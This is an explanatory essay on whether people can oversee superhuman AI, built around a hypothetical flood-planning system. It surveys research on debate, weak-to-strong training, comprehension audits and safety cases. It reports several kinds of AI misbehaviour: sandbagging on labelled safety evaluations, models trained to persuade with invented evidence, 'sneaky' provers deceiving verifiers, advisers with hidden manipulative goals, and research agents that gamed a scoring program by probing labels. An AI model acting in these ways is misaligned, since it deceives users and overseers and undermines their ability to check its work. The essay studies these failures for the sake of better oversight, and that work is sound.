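Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested an AI fact-checker on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. It searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people working without it. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving those sentences to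 people and the others to the AI gave better results than using either alone.

Different groups then saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. On the 280 sentences, people who saw only its search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for people without help. This evidence raised accuracy from 71% to 79% when the AI's own verdict was correct, and did no harm when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to as much as 86% when the verdict was correct, but people did significantly worse than the unaided group when it was wrong, and there was no measurable gain overall. Showing two opposing explanations side by side neither helped nor misled people, possibly because they ignored both.

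Even the benefit of the evidence was gone when Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, who had by then had more practice. Unaided individuals had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. The quotations no longer helped raters on the difficult sentences, and the full output, with its verdict and confidence score, made them do worse. The flood engineer is also in a weaker position than these raters. The researchers could set aside sentences on which people were better than the AI, but there may be no gate settings on which she is better.

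An earlier experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), shows more clearly how explanations affect people's judgment. In it, 80 people checked difficult claims, such as that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and the planet has more than 13 moons. Some saw only the claim, some also saw passages from Wikipedia, and others also saw a short explanation by ChatGPT, whose verdict was right for 78% of the claims. People judged 73% of claims correctly with the passages and 74% with the explanation, compared with 59% with the claim alone. Reading the explanation took one minute, while reading the passages took two and a half.

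Each claim had only two possible answers, so the published accuracy figures also show how often people gave the same answer as ChatGPT, whether or not they had seen its answer.

| What people saw | Matched ChatGPT when it was right | Matched ChatGPT when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 51% | 10 points |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 46% | 33 points |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 65% | 22 points |

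The passages made people more likely to agree with ChatGPT when it was right and less likely when it was wrong. The explanation made them more likely to agree whether ChatGPT was right or wrong, as one would expect if it partly persuaded them. When asked for their reasons, people often said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it contained quotations, but the quotations or the reasoning could be wrong.

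Average accuracy can hide this effect, and will hide it more as AI improves. If ChatGPT had been right about 95% of the claims and people had reacted the same way, readers of its explanations would have judged about 84% of the claims correctly, and readers of the passages about 78%. The explanations would look better, but their readers would still catch only 35% of ChatGPT's mistakes, compared with 54% for readers of the passages. An overseer whose job is to catch mistakes should therefore prefer the passages.

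### Experiments that a person can run

If evidence is safer than a verdict, an assistant could go further and give the overseer an experiment to run. The research organisation Transluce plans to build assistants like this to answer questions about another AI's behaviour. In an example from Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight*, someone asks when an AI sandbags, or deliberately performs below its ability. The assistant turns the question into a short program that gives the AI a batch of tasks twice, once labelled "safety eval" and once without the label. Another AI scores the replies from 0 to 10, and the program reports sandbagging if the average is more than 1.5 points lower with the label. The assistant looks for kinds of task where this happens, and a person can then run the program herself.

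To train such an assistant, Transluce proposes to write about 100,000 programs of this sort and run each on about 10,000 inputs. The assistant would learn to predict the outputs, and nobody would have to label them because running a program produces the right answer. The proposal gives no results for a finished assistant.

The river authority could use such a program to test whether its AI plans worse when it believes that nobody will check. The engineer would not have to take the assistant's word for the answer, but she would still have to judge whether the program tests what she meant to test, much as someone has to read a theorem's statement before relying on its proof in Lean. Somebody also chose the threshold of 1.5 points, and an AI awards the points.

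Experimenting on the planner would give her grounds to trust it, but she still wouldn't know why the nearly full reservoir should hold its water. She might learn why by experimenting on the plan itself. If an assistant released the water in the simulator and showed her the two crests meeting at the town, she could see the reason for herself, then vary the release time to find out when the danger passes.

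### When training rewards approval

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people approve of or that a second model predicts they would. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes models more correct or only more convincing. Thirty-five people had three minutes to check each answer about a long passage they could consult, and ten students had ten minutes to check each program. None of them knew whether an answer or program came from the model before or after RLHF.

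After the training, the share of answers that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the version, but the share that were correct hardly changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version and from 47% to 70% in another. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. The trained model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers and contradicted itself less. Its programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on running a few simple tests, which many faulty programs passed.

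These results are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original conclusion. In the programming experiment, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, rather than for predicted human approval. The original study still shows that people given a few minutes to check can accept bad answers of this kind, but it is weak evidence that ordinary training produces them. Judge hacking also appeared in the debate experiments with AI judges, so the underlying worry does not depend on this study.

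One response is to reward answers that are easy to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 with prover-verifier training, a method that borrows its roles from interactive proofs. They trained a small verifier to tell correct solutions to school mathematics problems from wrong ones. They then trained a more capable prover in one of two roles, rewarding a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. They repeated the cycle so that each new verifier learned from the sneaky prover's latest wrong solutions.

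As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though the method had rewarded it only for convincing a small model. They also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. The same procedure taught one prover to explain more clearly and the other to deceive more effectively, so its value to an overseer depends on whether she knows which prover she is using.

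The model whose solutions were easiest to check gained about half as much accuracy as a model trained only to be correct. School problems have short solutions that a person can follow, so the loss of accuracy could be greater for a flood plan that depends on thousands of small trade-offs. The authority might reasonably accept that loss for a clearer plan, but the town would suffer the damage if the plan allowed more flooding.

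### A third AI that warns the user

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) studied an LLM "warden" that reads a person's conversation with an AI adviser and privately warns the person if it detects manipulation. The warden can't block the adviser or read its private reasoning. In the main experiment, 120 people each made four decisions: whom to hire, which files to let a coding agent use, which business strategy to present, and where to invest. In two of the four, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high fee.

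Advisers with a hidden goal achieved it 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. This is encouraging for supervising strong AI with weaker AI, because the warden was a weaker model than the adviser. The warden's effect was smallest in the hiring task, where it was not statistically significant.

When advisers were honest, the warden reduced the share of people who made the appropriate decision by 8.6 percentage points. In the investment task, it sometimes treated an honest adviser's interest in expected returns as a sign of manipulation. If being manipulated and being too cautious are equally harmful, these figures imply that a warden does more good than harm only when at least one adviser in five is manipulative. Being manipulated may well be more harmful, in which case a warden is worth having even when fewer advisers are manipulative.

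The experiment measured what people decided, so it does not show whether they understood the warnings. Someone who rejected the expensive fund may simply have followed the warden instead of the adviser, and the results with honest advisers suggest that some people did. In the file task, though, people often offered an honest agent the specific files it needed instead of the whole folder. They seem to have understood the reason for the warning and used it to find a compromise.

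### Tests that a persuaded person would fail

People's sense of having learned something is a poor guide to whether an AI helped them understand. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI shifted beliefs substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants whose AI promoted the theory rated it as more informative, and reported more trust in AI, than those whose AI argued against it. Arguments against a theory did more often change beliefs by a large amount, and a later correction could undo the effect of the false arguments. But someone has to know the truth to issue a correction, and perhaps nobody knows the truth about the flood plan.

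To tell understanding from persuasion, an examiner needs to ask for something that a person who was only persuaded could not supply. The most familiar test is to explain the decision unaided, so the engineer would put the critique away and say why the reservoir should hold its water. This exposes people who remember only the conclusion. But as with STOC's videos, fluency can hide a lack of understanding, and the examiner must know enough to notice. That becomes harder as decisions move further beyond what any person could have worked out.

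It is harder to prepare for a test that asks her to predict the effect of a change, and the judge of a debate could be given the same kind of test. For example, she could be asked whether the town would flood if a gate jammed half open. Someone who guesses has about a 1% chance of getting at least nine out of ten such yes-or-no questions right. The examiner doesn't have to understand the plan, because the simulator can supply the answers. A person might learn to predict the simulator through long practice without being able to give reasons, so it would be sensible to ask for an explanation as well.

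An examiner could also plant a flaw. He might swap the opening times of two dams, confirm in the simulator that the altered plan floods the town, and see whether the engineer notices. He should mix in some sound plans, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every flaw. The engineer must work without the critic. The people in the trial by Saunders and colleagues could see the critiques, so their 45% measures what they and the AI could find together. Planted flaws may differ from the ones an AI makes on its own, as McAleese and colleagues acknowledge about their inserted bugs.

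Sandwiching needs experts who know the right answers, but prediction and planted flaws need only a simulator that people have good reason to trust. These two methods could therefore test whether people understand a plan that no expert could have written. They would be much less useful for a decision about whether to release a prisoner, because nobody can reliably work out what would have happened if the decision had gone the other way.

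### Comprehension audits

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) proposes making tests of understanding a condition of continuing AI research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code, and people seem to be reading less of it. In the paper's study of open-source AI projects, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code fell to 36% of their early 2024 rate by June 2026. The paper also cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which using AI to learn a new programming library made developers worse at understanding its concepts and at reading and debugging code.

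In a comprehension audit, independent experts choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and study it before telling the people responsible that they have chosen it. They then question those people at short notice, for perhaps ninety minutes, in something like a thesis defence. The people being questioned may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer. The experts ask follow-up questions to catch rehearsed answers, and give credit only for what people understood when they approved the work.

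How much a person must understand depends on the subject:

- The contributors need a thorough understanding of the design, what the software does and how they made their decisions.
- They need good familiarity with the main findings and how they analysed the results.
- They don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what is generally known in the industry.

The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail, and one critical gap is enough for a fail. After a fail, the organisation must pause any release that depends on the work until the contributors can show that they understand it. Nobody should face discipline for failing, since people who fear for their jobs have more reason to cheat.

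Auditors would examine only a sample of the work. If a share f of all contributions would fail, and the auditors choose n of them at random, their chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a quarter of cases would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If one in twenty would fail, it takes 90 audits. Spot checks like these can therefore reveal a widespread problem but could easily miss a single failure, so the river authority would have to audit the flood plan specifically.

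Nobody has yet tried the method. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of 22 audits, which would take about 150 hours of laboratory staff time and 1,000 hours of auditors' time, not counting the work needed to give the auditors access. Each audit would therefore need roughly 45 hours from people with the expertise to do the research themselves. Bodkin and colleagues admit that if the pilot found no gaps, it couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the audits were too weak to find the gaps. A comparison group would help. Auditors could also question some people who had read only an AI's summary of the work, without being told who they were. If those people passed too, the audits would be measuring fluency rather than understanding.

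The standard also applies to the team as a whole. For each important question, at least one contributor has to give an adequate answer, but different people can answer different questions. A team could therefore pass even if no one on it meets the tracing condition. If auditors think to ask how the parts work together, they should catch the case of two dams that are each safe alone but not together.

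The auditors may use AI to prepare, but they must grade the answers using their own understanding. They could not do this for a plan whose reasons no human can follow. If the authority applied this rule to its flood plan and nobody could explain the odd gate settings, the plan would fail the audit and not be used, however well it had performed in the simulator.

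## Can people supervise AI output they do not comprehend?

Debate, decomposition and AI critics all try to make a decision understandable to a person, so they help little if no one will ever be able to understand the reasons for the flood plan. Weak-to-strong generalization does not require the supervisor to understand the decision. Developers train a strong AI on people's best judgments, mistakes included, hoping it will learn what the people were trying to judge and so be right even where they were wrong.

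Suppose the river authority's engineer marks a thousand old operating plans as safe or unsafe and gets 80% of them right. Developers could then train a strong AI on her marks and ask it whether this year's plan is safe. A 2025 post, also titled *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, compares this approach to iterated amplification without the amplification, because the supervisor labels the examples without help from copies of the AI.

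### A small model teaches a large one

To find out whether this works, researchers need a task with known answers and a supervisor who often gets them wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small AI model as the supervisor:

1. They trained the small model, the teacher, on correct labels for half of the data, for instance on whether answers to science questions were right.
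2. The teacher labelled the other half, making mistakes.
3. They trained a larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
4. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, meaning the best that one could expect of the student.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 80% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 20 points of the 30-point gap, a PGR of two thirds. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with open models, points out that a student that imitated its teacher perfectly, including its mistakes, would have a PGR of 0.

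The original experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. On 22 language tasks, students almost always beat their teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. In chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the teacher was nearly as strong as they were, but almost nothing when the teacher was very weak. Using models of intermediate size, each teaching the next, helped with chess. Results were worst for reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on this task. RLHF relies on such predictions, and Burns and colleagues concluded that it would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

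They got much better results on the language tasks by letting the student partly overrule its teacher. Their "auxiliary confidence loss" trains the student towards a mixture of two answers:

target = (1 − α) × teacher's probability + α × student's own answer.

The training target is a weighted average of the teacher's probability and the student's own answer, which counts as 1 for true and 0 for false. The student's weight, α, rises to 0.75 for the largest students. At that weight, if the teacher gives a statement a 70% chance of being true but the student thinks it false, the target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0, or 17.5%, so training pushes the student further towards its own answer. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this method raised the typical performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 25% to nearly 80%. It slightly lowered performance when the student was not much stronger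 than the teacher, presumably because the student's answers were then not much more reliable than the teacher's.

### Why the student can do better

The labels contain no information that the teacher lacked, so any improvement over the teacher has to come from the student. Burns and colleagues suggest that a strong model has already learned concepts such as truth from its earlier training. The labels then only have to indicate which concept its trainers want, and they can do that even if many are wrong.

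How much a student can improve on its teacher depends heavily on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. If the engineer mislabels one plan in five at random, about 800 of every thousand similar plans still have the right label, and a student that learns the most common label will be right about all thousand. If she always mislabels a plan as safe when two moderate releases meet at the town, the student can learn that mistake as easily as any other rule. In a simple test by Burns and colleagues, students trained on labels with random mistakes became much more accurate than the labels. When the task was built so that the student could reproduce the teacher's mistakes exactly, it hardly improved on the teacher, although the labels were just as accurate.

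Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make this exact for a simple kind of student. They divide the teacher's error into a part L that the student can represent, and therefore learns, and a part F that it can't represent and filters out. The student also has an error A that it would make even with correct labels. With squared errors,

teacher's error = L + F, and student's error = L + A.

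The student does better than its teacher exactly when F is larger than A. In one example, teachers with the same average error of 5 leave the student with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in another. A supervisor's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much an AI will learn from her. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) explains the same effect through complementary knowledge. A student that is right 60% of the time can reach 75% by learning from a teacher that is right 70% of the time, if each knows things that the other doesn't.

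### Learning what the supervisor would say

A strong enough student can learn from the engineer's marks either which plans are safe or which plans this engineer calls safe. The second fits the marks better because it also accounts for her mistakes. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, fitting the labels should give perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. In their experiments, students with much weaker teachers often improved at first, then got worse as they began to pick up the teacher's errors. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude from theory that too much optimisation makes the student rely too heavily on weak labels.

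One of the 2023 experiments made imitation as easy as possible by adding the teacher's opinion to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, and even with the confidence loss it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046. An AI that has read much of what people have written may be able to predict an engineer's opinion almost as easily as if the question included it.

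The student might also learn something that is neither the truth nor the supervisor's opinion. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods that train without labels, or only with labels for easy questions. When the task was to tell true political statements from false ones, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning, even though the prompt specified truth. Given a mixture of mathematics and questions of political value, one method came to mark every liberal answer as correct. The study did not test weak-to-strong training, but the confidence loss similarly reinforces the model's existing tendencies. The researchers warn that such failures may go unnoticed, because people would use these methods mainly where they have no correct labels to check against.

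The student model's confidence doesn't reliably reveal the failure either. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) proposes correcting for biased data by retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about. But *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) points to cases where the student is confidently wrong exactly in its teacher's blind spots, and retraining would reinforce those mistakes.

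### Better methods, and a flattering measure

Much of the work since 2023 has tried to avoid training the student on bad labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses weak labels only on questions the strong model does not already seem able to answer. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) found that discarding doubtful labels can lower the quality of the remaining questions, so that students do badly on hard ones. By improving both the labels and the questions, it reached a PGR of up to 100% on some models. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) have the weak model only suggest how to revise an answer, without having to label it or identify which answer is right.

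Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to estimate from the teacher's internal activity whether each of the teacher's labels was correct. They kept only the labels the network rated highest, and on general-knowledge questions 98% of these were right. The results below are for the student Qwen3-14B, whose teacher scored 52.6%. The PGR column applies the 2023 formula to their scores.

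| Training of the student | Accuracy | PGR | Share of the possible gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 78% | 0% |
| Weak labels chosen at random | 86.0% | 97% | 87% |
| Weak labels with the highest trust | 87.1% | 100% | 101% |
| Correct labels | 87.0% | 100% | 100% |

The filtered labels were as good as correct ones. But the table also shows a weakness of the PGR. The student had "recovered" 78% of the gap before training, because it was already much better than its teacher. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this by measuring from the untrained student, which gives the figures in the last column. The difference can matter a lot, because some of the chess students in the 2023 experiments did better than their teachers but worse than they would have without training. For the engineer, the comparison with the untrained AI is more useful, because it shows whether her marks helped.

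A trust function also has to be trained on questions with known answers. It worked on different questions in the same format but did poorly when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess. The authority might have plenty of solved cases for small rivers but none for a system of forty reservoirs.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports on AI agents that did the research themselves. Two human researchers first spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on judging chat replies. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but their second-best method worsened results on coding.

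The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked to a program that scored them against the correct labels, which nobody could do in the situation they were studying. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes how some agents exploited this, for instance by changing one answer at a time and watching the score to work out the right label. Others ignored the teacher and ran the code they were supposed to judge. The researchers disqualified entries when they caught cheating, but even honest attempts could adapt to the test, so the results on mathematics and coding are better evidence than the 0.97. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

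The people in charge could still understand the agents' methods, and checking them took much less time than inventing them would have. Wen, Qiu and colleagues expect this to change if agents optimise only for the score, and suggest training them to keep their ideas understandable. Otherwise the engineer might rely on an AI whose judgments she can't follow, and its developers might not understand the method used to train it.

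### How well a small model stands in for a person

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. First, their students were poor at imitating small models, and the larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes. A superhuman AI may be very good at imitating people, so it may copy more of their mistakes. Second, the students had probably seen many of the tasks in their earlier training, in text by people who knew the answers. Nobody has written down how to run forty reservoirs as well as the AI does, so that ability may be harder to draw out.

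They tested the second worry with image models that had learned from pictures without labels. They trained one of these models on labels from an older model that was right 56.6% of the time. The student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of about 42%. Weak supervision can therefore draw out an ability that was not demonstrated in the student's earlier training, though the task here was recognising ordinary objects, which people do well.

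*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) includes a small experiment with real people as the weak teachers, the only test here that combines human teachers with superhuman ability. The task was to tell which of two blog posts a man wrote, and models are much better at this than people. Five people were right 60% of the time on test questions, and only 53.8% of the time on the 48 examples they labelled for the model. A model that saw these examples did not reach its full ability. The same model did better when it chose its own labels by looking for a set in which each label was predictable from the others and none contradicted each other. It then reached about 80%, as high as with correct labels. However, this is only one task, and labels that are barely better than chance give a model very little information to learn from.

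The drawback of leaving people out is that a model cannot work out an unusual preference if nobody tells it. Wen, Ankner and colleagues also invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and their method did no better than chance at finding the preferred poems, as they had expected. The authority may have unusual preferences too. For example, it may have promised to keep one village's cemetery dry even if that harms some farmland. To respect that promise, the AI would have to learn about it from people, and it may then also learn the mistakes in their labels.

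### Control without comprehension

Suppose weak-to-strong training succeeds, and the AI judges plans correctly even where the engineer's marks were wrong. It might then meet the tracking condition, because its verdicts would change with the danger to the town. But nobody could explain those verdicts, and it is doubtful that anyone would understand the system well enough to meet the tracing condition.

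One can argue that this is enough control. The engineer wanted the town to stay dry, and her marks expressed that imperfectly, so the AI would still be acting on her reasons. A plan that protects the town when her own choice would have flooded it serves her purpose better. People accept something similar from each other. An old gate operator may know when to open a gate without being able to explain how he knows, and few would say that the authority that employs him has lost control of the river. The tracing condition also does not require anyone to explain each decision.

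Some methods can limit harm even when people don't understand the AI at all. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a setting that makes an AI agent more cautious after each bad outcome and less cautious after each good one. This keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes close to a chosen target, even if the agent is working against its overseers. But someone has to be able to see each bad outcome, and there have to be many decisions. If a dam floods a town once in thirty years, for example, the floods provide almost no data for adjusting the setting.

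The main objection is that the engineer can't tell whether the training succeeded. Tracking has to be demonstrable, and her only evidence is her own marks. Suppose she marked 100 plans and got 80 right. An AI that copies her will agree with her on all 100, and an AI that is always right will agree with her on 80. An AI that contradicts her only on 20 plans she marked correctly will also agree with her on 80, but it will be right on just 60. If she picks the AI that agrees with her most, she will get the one that copies her. If she wants one that can disagree with her, she can't use her marks to distinguish the AI that is always right from the one that is right on 60.

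More unlabelled plans would not help. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that a student with several teachers usually learned to rely most on the best one without being told which it was. Li and Cai prove that this is not guaranteed. They construct two worlds that are identical in the teachers' answers and in everything else one could observe without correct labels, yet a particular teacher helps the student in one and harms it in the other. Someone has to supply some correct answers, and these may be hard to find for plans beyond any expert. The gate operator's case is different because the authority has spent years seeing what the river does after he opens the gates.

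The engineer's own objections also become much less useful. Yao and colleagues extend a theorem that, under favourable conditions, a student outperforms its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. If those conditions hold, the more the AI contradicts the engineer, the more reassured she should be, but otherwise the same disagreement could mean that the AI is badly wrong. An overseer who can't tell whether the conditions hold has no good way to use her judgment to restrain the system.

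Tracing is difficult for the same reason. To know what the AI may do to the town, someone has to know whether it learned "safe", "what the engineer calls safe" or something else that usually goes with safety. Burns and colleagues explicitly assume that the model is not already deceptive, and that it has a concept, such as honesty, that it extends to new cases in ways people would endorse if they understood everything it does. A person who vouches for the AI's verdict relies on both assumptions, and the 2023 experiments don't establish either for superhuman systems.

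The argument for control without comprehension is therefore much stronger for some decisions than for others. A waterworks might let an AI adjust chlorine levels every few minutes, with sensors measuring the result within the hour. After a month the operators would have thousands of outcomes, and they could reasonably say that the system responds to their reasons even though nobody can explain its adjustments. The flood plan involves only one decision a season, and in most years the town would have stayed dry even under a bad plan.

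## Is it enough to answer for the oversight procedure?

The waterworks operators can't explain why the AI added chlorine at ten past three, but they do know how the sensors work, how often they fail and what makes the system shut down. Perhaps that is all one should ask of people who supervise very capable AI. Under this proposal, they study and test the protocol that checks the AI's decisions, and then answer for having used it rather than separately for each decision it lets through.

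The river authority's protocol might require two AIs to debate the flood plan, an independently built simulator to test it against 500 floods, and a team of engineers to inspect a random sample of gate settings. The engineer's signature would mean that the authority had followed this procedure and that she had good grounds to think it adequate. She can prepare much better to sign for the procedure than for the plan itself, because people designed the procedure and it can stay the same from year to year.

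The engineer would still have a lot to learn. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) argues that an overseer generally needs to understand a system's inputs and outputs, its components, how these interact, and how the whole system responds to different kinds of change. It also warns that a person who merely approves what a computer has already decided adds only a "veneer of human oversight". The proposal could avoid this, since the engineer has real choices to make while designing the protocol, even if she has few left when the plan arrives.

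### Two readings of the tracing condition

The tracing condition requires one person to understand both the system and her own accountability for it. On a lenient reading of the first requirement, she only needs to understand what the AI and its checks can do and how they fail. On a strict reading, someone must understand the reasons for each grave decision.

The lenient reading fits both the wording and the idea of tracing. The drunk driver answers for the crash because of an earlier choice, and adopting a protocol is an earlier choice too. Many institutions already work this way. Suppose the director of a blood bank approves a screening test that she knows will miss one infected donation in a million. If infected blood reaches a patient, she can't say why the test missed that donation, and few people would ask her to. Most would instead ask whether she knew the miss rate, whether she could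 have bought a better test, and whether her staff followed the instructions.

Suppose a parole board refuses to release a prisoner. He asks why, and the chair replies that the board's protocol is wrong less than 1% of the time. She would have said the same if the protocol had recommended release, so her reply can't explain why the decision went against him. It also gives him nothing to dispute, such as a false entry in his record. A householder who hears only that the flood plan passed its checks is in much the same position. The best argument for the strict reading is that a procedure's reliability is a reason to accept any outcome it produces, so it can't be a reason for one outcome rather than another.

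A defender of the lenient reading can reply that the reasons for using a procedure also count as reasons for the decisions made with it. If the authority had explained before the season how it checks its plans, how often the checks fail and what the alternatives were, and the town had agreed, then "we followed the procedure" would be a decent answer. That seems right where a risk falls on many people who could all expect to benefit from the procedure. It is much less convincing for the prisoner, who agreed to nothing and wants to know about his own case. The lenient reading may therefore settle whom to blame for a bad procedure but still leave some of the people affected without the explanation they deserve.

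Having the engineer answer for the protocol would also be fairer to her, because people could blame her for skipping a test that any competent engineer would have run, but not for a failure that no reasonable test would have revealed. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) points out that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the person's control, and that the law should avoid making that person a scapegoat.

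### What validating a protocol would take

Even on the lenient reading, somebody must have good grounds for trusting the protocol. One way to set out those grounds is a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case for the debate protocol. In their example, an AI does research inside the company that made it. It works for perhaps twelve hours in a data centre with no outside connection, then hands over something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. The main risk Buhl and colleagues consider is that the AI will sabotage the research, for instance by faking results.

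The developers would take four steps:

1. They choose a setting in which a small number of wrong decisions can do only a little harm.
2. They train the AI by debate, under rules that make honesty the best strategy for both debaters.
3. They look for evidence that the AI isn't holding back in training. An AI that never tries a certain winning argument, for example, prevents training from reinforcing it.
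4. They keep debating the AI's work and retraining it while it is in use.

They then have to defend four claims: that training brought the debaters close to their best possible play, that debaters who play that well are wrong in only a small share of cases, that this share will stay small while the AI is in use, and that the company can tolerate that many errors.

Several of these claims depend on things that nobody yet knows how to establish. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to get the evidence for step 3, though they list half a dozen ideas. The protocol has to defeat obfuscated arguments. The people who judge the smallest questions also must not share serious biases, because debaters can learn to exploit a bias, whereas random mistakes average out during training. Some of the evidence boxes in their diagram of the argument are empty. All four researchers work at the British government's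 AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which concludes in its post on the sketch that the argument "isn't that strong with current techniques". Someone asked to vouch for a debate protocol could at least use the sketch as a list of what she would be taking on trust.

The restriction to low stakes is harder to remove than any of these gaps. Buhl and colleagues take their definition from Paul Christiano. Let ρ be the most harm a single decision can do, and k the number of decisions the AI makes before its developers retrain it. A setting is low-stakes if

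ρ × k

is small compared with everything at stake. Suppose the AI takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, so that it makes about ten mistakes. If sabotage would take fifty wrong actions, it is practically impossible. If one wrong action is enough, the chance that it will happen is over 99.99%. The calculation fails if mistakes come in coordinated clusters, which is one reason for resetting the data centre after each run. Buhl and colleagues also assume that every mistake does as much harm as it could, since they cannot tell where the judges' errors lie.

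The flood plan is high-stakes, because one badly timed release can flood the town. Retraining the AI afterwards might protect the town next year, but it would come too late to prevent that flood. Buhl and colleagues accept that their last two claims fail in high-stakes settings, and that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't be low-stakes. They hope developers could hold debates about many candidate actions before the AI takes any of them, but are far from confident that this would work. Their sketch also excludes questions about values, so it could not justify a plan that keeps a cemetery dry at the expense of farmland.

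*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes a more general criticism of AI safety cases. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use the safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. In AI, safety cases have tended to be arguments, made once a system exists, that it is safe enough to deploy. This criticism seems to apply less to the debate sketch, which covers training and use as well as release. But it is a good warning for the river authority, which might otherwise buy a planner and then look for reasons to trust it.

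### Three hundred audits without a mistake

The most direct way to test a protocol is to audit some of the decisions it has approved. Suppose auditors choose 300 at random, check each one thoroughly and find nothing wrong. If a share e of all approved decisions is wrong, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − e)³⁰⁰.

When e is 1%, this comes to 4.9%. The auditors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%, meaning that a protocol with a higher rate would get through 300 audits without a mistake less than 5% of the time. In general, n audits without a mistake give an upper bound of roughly 3/n. A single mistake among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

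An error rate of 1% still allows 10,000 wrong decisions in a million. Some other technologies have to meet much stricter standards. The United States, for example, requires aircraft to have a fatality rate below one per 100,000 hours, as Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. To show that a protocol is wrong less than once in 100,000 decisions, auditors would need about 300,000 audits that found no errors. The river authority approves one plan a season, so collecting even 300 audits would take three centuries. It would have to rely on simulated seasons or on plans for other rivers.

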